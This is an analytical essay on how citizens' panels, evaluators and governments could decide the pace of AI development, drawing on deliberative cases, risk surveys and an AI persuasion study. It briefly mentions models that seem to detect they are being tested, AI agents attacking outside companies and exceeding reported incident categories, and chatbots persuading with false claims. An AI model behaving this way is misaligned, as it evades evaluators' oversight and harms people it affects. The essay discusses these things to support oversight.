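Birch's procedure is probably the best starting point for a parliament, because it specifies who answers which question and leaves the final decision with people voters can remove. It would be stronger if it also included the National Research Council's early discussion of what to count and Christiano's explicit trade-offs.

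### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher of science Heather Douglas has made the best-known modern case against cleanly separating values from evidence. "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000) develops an argument Richard Rudner made in 1953. Evidence never makes a scientific claim certain, so a scientist must judge whether it is strong enough to accept the claim. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgement.

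Douglas added that scientists make such judgements long before they reach a conclusion. In one of her examples, pathologists looked at the same liver slides from a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and disagreed about which tumours were cancerous. Counting doubtful tumours as cancerous lowers the chance of missing a real danger but raises the chance of a false alarm. AI evaluators face a similar problem when they have to decide whether to pass a model that behaved well but seems to have detected that it was being tested.

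Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to others. Suppose one panel thinks releasing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as delaying a safe one. It should delay if the chance of danger is above about 2 per cent. A panel that thinks it only four times as bad should delay if the chance is above 20 per cent. If an evaluator reports a 10 per cent chance, both panels can use that figure, the first to delay and the second to release. If the evaluator instead reports that the model is "safe enough", the evaluator has made the decision for them.

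That advice is good, but it does not fully answer Douglas. An evaluator who settles on 10 per cent has accepted that the evidence supports 10 rather than 5 or 20, and that number depends partly on how the team classified the doubtful passes.

The best reply accepts that experts cannot be free of values but limits how values may influence them. Douglas herself proposes that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands but may not take the place of evidence. An evaluator who is frightened of AI may insist on more tests, but may not report a failure that did not happen. Birch also concedes that experts will make some value judgements, but argues that these can be challenged, since a panel member can ask why an expert called something highly likely.

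Organisers can also ask evaluators to report every result twice, once with the doubtful cases counted as passes and once with them counted as failures. If pacing comes out ahead both times, the classification does not affect the decision. If the answer changes, the panel should choose the standard. Lay people can set such a standard, as the Cambridge board did when it demanded safety beyond all reasonable doubt. The scientific condition in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence has the same problem, because scientists cannot agree that a system is safe without some view of how safe it needs to be.

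### Experts who stay apart

Experts disagree widely about AI risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists debated with superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap.

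A disagreement of this size can change which strategy someone should choose. If all three risks in the worked example were a tenth as large, pacing would be better than full speed only for people willing to wait more than 10 years per point, and a pause would be better than pacing only for those willing to wait more than 70. Someone willing to wait five years per point should then switch from pacing to full speed, even though their values had not changed.

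In a later project, the institute brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics. After weeks of discussion, the median worried participant still gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic 0.12 per cent. But for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the figures were 40 and 30 per cent. So the groups disagreed mostly about how soon things might go wrong. This is useful to a panel because a sceptic who expects trouble in 200 years might still support doing safety research in the meantime.

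Experts' answers also depend on wording. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power from AI was 5 per cent. Respondents asked specifically about this happening through humans' failure to control AI gave a median of 10 per cent. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so these numbers are rough impressions.

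All three exercises took place before AI agents attacked outside companies in July 2026, so a panel would need new estimates. Amodei's warning about a more capable swarm of agents is more recent, but he said only that it could take over much of the internet, so a year without such a takeover would not prove him wrong. The older surveys also asked for the overall risk from AI, but a panel needs to know the risk under each strategy, because an expert who is very worried about AI may still think a pause would barely help.

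Averaging the estimates would hide why the experts disagree. The National Academies recommend telling people whether uncertainty comes from chance, lack of knowledge or conflicting theories. More tests can fix a lack of knowledge about what today's models do, but they will help much less if experts disagree about whether those models are any guide to superintelligence. In that case, the panel should see which strategy would be best under each theory and decide how much it would regret relying on the wrong theory.

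### Evidence inside the companies

An expert can also be wrong because a company has not shared what it knows. If a company publishes 18 tests that its model passed, readers learn little unless they also know how many it ran in total.

The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit in September 2026 could close much of this gap. An on-site evaluator can see tests that went badly, ask engineers what worried them, and notice when managers ignore a safety commitment. But so far evaluators have not had full access, and an evaluator who depends on a company for access has a reason to soften criticism of it.

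Whether a panel can rely on such evaluators depends more on the terms of their access than on how many of them are let in. A public body should choose and pay the evaluators, using a levy on the companies if necessary. The evaluators should be able to pick their own tests and publish their conclusions without the company's approval. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell whether an evaluator's silence means there was nothing to report. Companies have a fair claim to protect trade secrets, and some results would help attackers, but evaluators can usually publish how serious a problem is without explaining how to reproduce it.

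The panel also needs a rule for evidence that a company withholds. It could tell evaluators to assume the worst plausible case wherever a company refuses access. This would sometimes overstate the danger, and the panel should admit that it is choosing caution. But it would give companies a reason to grant access, whereas giving them the benefit of the doubt would reward those that withheld the most.

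### A sequence a government could use

The procedure below draws on all five proposals, though Hanson's markets play a minor role. The panel states its values before it sees the risk estimates, because people who already know which strategy the estimates support can adjust their values to fit.

1. The legislature names the decision and a date by which it will respond. It publishes a shortlist of strategies and defines each one closely enough for an outsider to check, including which training runs a pause would stop. People with a stake in the decision can add any feasible option.
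2. A panel of about 150 people, chosen by lottery, hears from affected groups and decides which outcomes to count.
3. The panel records how much delay it would accept for each point of risk, what standard of proof it wants, and how to treat missing evidence. It tests its answers with more than one wording. It can revise them later, but must publish both versions.
4. Evaluators whom a public body has appointed collect the companies' evidence. They estimate the results of each strategy as numerical ranges, include dissenting estimates, and do not recommend a strategy. Betting markets can supplement their work on questions that time will settle within a year or two.
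5. Analysts combine the estimates with the panel's trade-offs, as in the worked example. If one strategy wins across the plausible range, the panel can stop waiting for better numbers. If not, the government pays for research on the estimates that would change the result.
6. The panel makes a recommendation and names the findings that would change its mind, which would make it harder for politicians to keep finding new reasons for an old policy, as they did with the Swiss moratorium on GM crops. The legislature decides, and explains itself if it rejects the advice.
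7. If there is an emergency, specialists diagnose it and officials act within limits that the panel has already set. A new panel reviews their conduct and reconsiders the strategy, using the evaluators' findings as well as the company's account.

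## What the cases share, where they differ and how participation fails

The table compares nine of the decisions and consultations described so far. It leaves out bodies that nobody has tried, such as a global assembly on AI.

| Case | Who chose the options | Who took part | Evidence they received | Did the result bind anyone? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, 1976–77 | City council and city manager | A handful of residents whom the manager picked | 75 hours of testimony, with cross-examination | No | The council allowed the research under a strict ordinance |
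| South Korea, 2017 | National government | 471 citizens from a random sample | A sourcebook with chapters by each side; expert sessions | No, but the president had promised to respect it | Construction resumed |
| Sweden, 1980 | Parliament | Three-quarters of the electorate | Party campaigns and news | No | More reactors, and a closing date that parliament later dropped |
| Switzerland, 2005 | Campaigners, through an initiative | Voters | Campaigns and news | Yes | A five-year ban on GM crops, since extended to 2030 |
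| California, 2024–26 | Legislators, under heavy lobbying | Legislators and the governor | Hearings, staff analysis, an expert report | Yes | A veto, a disclosure law, voluntary audits |
| US data centre votes, 2026 | Mostly petitioners | Local voters | Campaigns, news, their own electricity bills | Usually | The restrictive side won 46 of 47 |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic and a non-profit, with statements from participants | About 1,000 Americans who already followed AI | None | No | Anthropic adopted one principle |
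| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Sample responses to rank | No | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Swiss assembly on AI, 2025 | The members | 40 residents chosen by lottery | Talks by academics and politicians | No | No official response on record |

### Competence, representation and authority

Amateurs who had enough time mostly coped with technical material, contrary to what a supporter of guardianship, in Dahl's sense, would expect. The Cambridge board chose a containment standard stricter than the federal one, and scientists on both sides praised its work. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, a much larger panel, worked for nine months. *La Convention citoyenne sur le climat* (Berghmans, Rüdinger and Saujot, 2020), by researchers at the French policy institute IDDRI, concluded from that work that citizens can master a technical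 subject and understand the political disputes underlying it.

It is much harder to show that people judged a subject well than that they understood it, because nobody knows what would have happened in any of the nine cases if the answer had been the opposite. Time seems to matter more than who the participants are. Swedish voters and Korean panel members were all ordinary citizens deciding about reactors, but most of the Swedes followed a party, and the campaign's effect on their opinions wore off within two years. It would be useful to know whether the Korean panel's opinions lasted longer.

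In the table, representative groups show little sign of carrying more weight than other groups, even though they are supposed to. One official picked the Cambridge board, and the city followed its advice. The organisers of the Swiss assembly on AI balanced its members by age, sex, education and politics, but no authority has promised to act on what it says. Representation probably matters more to the losing side, because it gives them less reason to complain that the panel was rigged. It also rarely extends beyond one country. Only OpenAI consulted people in several countries at once, and it kept the decision for itself.

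A panel's advice did not need legal force to affect the decision. Cambridge and South Korea both followed advice they could have rejected. In both cases, the government had stopped the disputed work, so it needed an answer before the work could continue. It also had the power to carry out whatever the panel recommended, and the main recommendation was short enough for everybody to see whether officials had followed it. The Swiss assembly, by contrast, made about 20 proposals to various authorities that were not waiting for them.

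Nine cases are too few to prove this, and both panels let the work go ahead. A government might find it much harder to obey a panel that told a powerful company to stop.

### Missing options and substitute questions

Whoever writes the options can decide a good deal before anyone votes. Swedes could not vote to keep nuclear power indefinitely, and AI companies have not asked users whether to train the next model more slowly. One remedy is Birch's rule that outsiders may add any feasible option, and the other obvious one is to let participants write their own options.

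When participants write their own proposals, they may produce so many that a government can carry out the ones it likes and still claim to have listened. Members of the French climate convention, for example, produced 149. A panel on AI development strategies could start with an open list and narrow it to four or five before studying them in detail. This would take several more weeks, and some people would still see their favourite strategy dropped.

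A related failure is the proxy question, in which people vote on something close to the issue because they cannot vote on the issue itself. The data centre votes were the clearest example, since residents who feared AI voted for the same ban as those who feared higher electricity bills.

Towns could have added an advisory question on the pace of AI development to the same ballot, at little expense, to find out how many of the people who voted against a data centre were voting against AI. The answers would have had no legal force, and most voters would have answered without studying the issue, as they do in an opinion poll.

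### Who accepts the invitation, and who runs the meeting

Organisers choose whom to invite by lottery, but the people invited can decline. Only about one in forty of those invited to the Swiss assembly on AI volunteered. Pay, childcare and short sessions help with recruitment, but they make each member more expensive, so the organisers may have to settle for a smaller panel. A government could make service compulsory, as it does for juries. That would usefully bring in people who distrust the exercise, but a member who resents being there for several weekends may not read much.

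A cheaper check is to send the panel's opening questionnaire to a sample of the people who declined to join, and pay them to answer it. If their views on AI differ sharply from the members' views, the organisers should publish the difference alongside the panel's recommendations.

Capture is harder to detect, because the help that makes a panel's advice usable can also shape it. *Deliberating on climate action* (2021), based on observation of the French convention's debates, reports that the steering board was in constant contact with the members, that technical and legal experts contributed a great deal, and that the organisers pushed hard for consensus and left little room for dissent. This doesn't prove that anybody steered the result, and the experts' help may have made the proposals more effective. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl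 and Smith, 2025) found that the government responded better to the more detailed recommendations, but a panel that needs lawyers to provide that detail has to trust them.

The best protection is probably an organiser with no stake in the answer, briefings from opposing sides, and a right for any group of members to publish a dissent. But an independent organiser may be unable to get information from an AI company, and a minister who dislikes the recommendations can cite the dissent as a reason to do nothing. Allowing dissent is worth that risk, since a unanimous report that hides a serious disagreement will mislead people who rely on it.

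### Token participation

An organisation can also invite people in mainly to look as if it is listening. Mona Sloane, a sociologist, and three co-authors call this "participation-washing". In their view it is already common in international development, city planning and business, where consultation often gives approval to plans that officials or managers have already made. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, describe three forms of participation:

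- Participation as work is the labour that people put into AI systems, often without knowing it. They label images, solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and correct a program's mistakes. Many of them never agreed to this and receive no pay.
- Participation as consultation is a short project in which designers ask affected people for their views, with no commitment to involve them afterwards.
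- Participation as justice is a lasting partnership in which people who might be harmed help to design the system, and both sides benefit.

They recommend a remedy for each. Companies should ask users for consent, let them opt out, and pay those who contribute. Consultations should fit the place and the people concerned instead of following a standard format. Partnerships should be long-term, and companies should share what they know with their partners.

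Doing this everywhere is expensive. A company can offer the same model in a new country for very little extra money, but it cannot reuse a partnership with residents of one city in another. Sloane and her co-authors accept that partnerships "do not scale in frictionless ways" and want companies to budget for them. They doubt that a company can do the most demanding kind of participation at all, because it needs to make a profit and protect its secrets.

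Their paper argues from examples and does not measure how often participation is a sham. It also seems too critical of short consultations. The Korean panel took a few months, and a president changed his policy because of it.

A more practical test is to ask the organiser, before the consultation starts, which decision the answers could change and when the public will learn whether they changed it. Any company can publish a sentence or two answering these questions. OpenAI could have named its Model Spec, which it later revised. It is less clear what Anthropic could have named before it interviewed nearly 81,000 Claude users. The drawback is that a company required to promise something specific may prefer not to consult anyone.

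### How France handled 149 proposals

President Emmanuel Macron announced the climate convention in April 2019, after months of protests set off by a fuel tax. Its 150 members, chosen by lottery, met for seven sessions to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Macron had promised to submit their most fully developed proposals "sans filtre" (unfiltered) to a referendum or to parliament, or to enact them directly by regulation (Pech and Pisani-Ferry 2020, *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*). The members handed over their proposals in June 2020, and Macron rejected three and promised to pass on the other 146, according to Natura Sciences, a French environmental news site.

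People still disagree about how many of the proposals became law. *An Analysis of the Climate Bill*, written by Foulon and Delage for the climate consultancy Carbone 4, examined the government's bill as it stood in May 2021, before the Senate had considered it. It counted 18 proposals adopted as written, 105 adopted in part and 26 left out. Four years later, Averchenkova and her colleagues found that France had implemented 20 per cent of the proposals and another 51 per cent in a modified form.

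The two counts are closer than they seem. In Foulon and Delage's figures, 12 per cent of the proposals were adopted in full, 70 per cent in part and 17 per cent not at all. The later study counts more as adopted in full, but also more as not adopted at all (29 per cent). Both count most of the proposals as partly adopted, so the real dispute is over how much a government can change a proposal before it has broken its promise.

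Some of the changes were large. The members wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the bill set the limit at two and a half hours. According to Foulon and Delage, this affected only five routes, none of them profitable for Air France. The members also wanted to make ecocide, the severe destruction of nature, a crime, but the government made it a lesser offence. The members rated the government's handling of their work 3.3 out of 10.

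According to the bill's own impact study, it would not achieve the 40 per cent cut that the government had set the members as their target. Weaker measures might have been sensible if the members had asked for more than that target required.

The convention still achieved more than many people assume. Averchenkova and her co-authors found that its members made several recommendations that had not previously been part of the political debate. The government also predictably favored incentives over regulation when choosing among the recommendations. A panel that recommended binding limits on AI companies would therefore be proposing the kind of measure the French government was least willing to adopt.

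Macron's mistake was partly the promise itself, because he could control what he sent to parliament but not what parliament did with it. Lafont's objection to blindly following a small group also gives elected members a good reason to change the recommendations. Macron could have kept a more modest promise to answer every recommendation in writing by a fixed date, but ministers could still have rejected recommendations as long as they explained why.

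When the question is whether to go ahead with something, a government can create more pressure by pausing the work until it has replied. This worked in Cambridge and South Korea, but a pause is expensive and gives opponents of the work a reason to drag out the process.

### Three governments ask for comments on AI

Most governments that consult the public about AI do it by inviting written comments. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three of these consultations.

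| Country | Subject | Open for comments | Responses | What the government published afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Responsible AI | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 510 | An interim response that linked public concerns to planned actions |
| United States | Open release of model weights | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 326 | A report that did not show how comments had influenced it |
| Colombia | A roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 73 | A final roadmap six days later, with the draft's structure and content |

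They found that none of the three governments had advertised widely or given people enough help to comment well. The American request had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions. Colombia's ministry did not attach the draft roadmap to its call for comments, and one respondent complained of trouble finding it. More than half of the Colombian responses came from academics.

Aaronson and Moreno then rated the governments on a standard scale of public participation, to which they added two steps. They judged that all three had informed people, consulted them and acknowledged their comments, but that none had been responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, which also held roundtables and an online meeting for 345 people. They report that comments influenced Australia's decision to set up a temporary group of expert advisers.

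They also stress that far less than 1 per cent of the population took part in each country. Who took part is also a problem, because the people who send comments to a government are the ones who already follow the subject or have something to gain. South Korea's panel on nuclear reactors had 471 members, fewer than the 510 submissions in Australia, but the organisers had recruited them from a random sample.

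Aaronson and Moreno want governments to advertise more, explain the subject better, hold regular online meetings and show how they used the responses. The last is the most useful, although it takes staff time. Advertising would bring in more people, but participants would still be self-selected. A government could use written comments to collect arguments and evidence, which one well-informed person can supply. It could then survey a random sample to find out how widely people share a view, though it would have to pay for both.

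According to OECD figures that Aaronson and Moreno cite, only 32 per cent of people in member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

### Decisions that outlast their evidence

A public decision can also stay in force after the reasons for it no longer apply. The usual remedy is an expiry date, but Switzerland's ban on GM crops had one from the start, and parliament has extended it five times. Naming in advance the findings that would end the ban might have helped. An expiry date also creates uncertainty. Companies would invest less if a rule might lapse in two years, and lobbyists would know exactly when to press for changes.

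AI makes the problem worse because the evidence can change while people are still deliberating. The Korean process took three months, Cambridge's took six from the naming of the board to the ordinance, and the French convention sat for about nine. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single index of what AI models can do. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch's finding that the top model on this index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) dates the analysis to early July. At that rate, the lead would change about twice during a process as long as South Korea's and five times during one as long as France's.

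A panel should rule on what a model can do and how well its developer controls it, rather than on a named model, because much better models can come out while the panel sits. Epoch AI gives GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150 and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, a score of 161.3. An assembly that sat for the eight or nine months between them would have finished with a model 11 points ahead of the one it started with, a gap larger than the uncertainty of several points around each score. A new leader is not always much better than the last, however. Claude Fable 5 came out nearly seven weeks after GPT-5.5 Pro and scored 161.0, a difference within that uncertainty.

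### Standing bodies and limits agreed in advance

A standing body avoids some of the delay because its members already know the subject. The German-speaking community of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019, whose members are chosen by lottery and serve for 18 months. The council picks subjects and hands each one to a separate, temporary assembly. A small council of this kind for AI could keep up with evaluators' findings and call a larger panel when a finding seemed important.

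Members of a permanent council would gradually become less like the public they came from as they got to know company staff and lobbyists. Replacing a third of them every six months would limit this, though the organisers would have to keep training newcomers. A standing body can also become inactive when nobody is worried. Within about two years, Cambridge's Biohazards Committee had lost too many members to enforce anything.

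Agreeing on limits in advance saves more time. A panel could decide, for example, that no company may use a model to help build its successor until an outside evaluator has confirmed that staff can shut the model down. The rule would apply to whichever model came next, and officials could enforce it within days. The Cambridge ordinance similarly set a level of containment and banned any experiment that needed more.

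The weakness is that people can write limits only for dangers they have thought of. California's disclosure law listed the incidents that companies had to report, and OpenAI's agents then did something that was not on the list. A regulator could have the power to halt an activity for 30 days while the standing council meets, if the activity seems dangerous in a way the rules do not cover. This power would sometimes delay a harmless product, and a government could misuse it against a company it disliked.

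These two methods work best together, since with limits in place a council would not have to improvise in every emergency, and it could keep those limits up to date. Neither method would have much effect on developers in other countries.

### AI as a persuader

Members of a future panel will probably use AI to read about AI, so it matters how easily a chatbot could change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, with four experiments covering 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Researchers from the University of Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute and two other universities published it in June 2026 and have since revised it.

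In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI model. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. The AI models were more persuasive than every group:

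| Human persuaders | AI's advantage, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to the AI model raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

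The advantage seems to come from quantity. An AI model replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI models to roughly human speed and length, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were giving them false information.

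This is worrying for a citizens' panel mainly when a member talks to a single persuader and hears nobody argue the other side. Among participants who began by opposing a statement, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. Suppose a panel starts 60 to 40 against a proposal, every opponent has one such conversation, and no supporter changes sides. The panel would then be 69 per cent in favour at the AI rate and 54 per cent in favour at the lowest human rate. So an unopposed human could also reverse the result, and the lack of an opponent may matter more than whether the persuader is an AI model.

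The experiments do not show that AI could do the same to a well-run deliberation, where members hear both sides, question experts and argue with one another. The experiments tested neither group discussion nor speech, and their participants were paid volunteers chatting with strangers. A change of mind is also not evidence of manipulation, since deliberation is meant to change minds.

The study that members do at home is more likely to be the weak point. In the Korean deliberation on spent nuclear fuel at Wolseong, nearly all of the shift in opinion came before the final discussion. If members study with a chatbot, its maker could influence them most when they are alone. The risk would be especially high for a panel on the pace of AI development, because the chatbot's maker might be one of the companies the panel was judging.

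Organisers could supply a research assistant run by an independent body. Both sides would approve its instructions, its answers would be short, and fact-checkers could inspect its records. Members would lose some privacy, and nobody could stop them from using their own phones as well. It would also help to tell members that a long list of confident claims is persuasive whether or not the claims are true.

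A second vote would be another safeguard. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human conversations was no longer detectable. A panel normally votes on its last day, when any such effect is near its strongest, and the result may stand for years. Organisers could ask members to vote again a month or two later and publish both results. Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure how much of the effect remains after a few weeks, so organisers would have to guess how long to wait, and every extra week would make the panel's evidence older.
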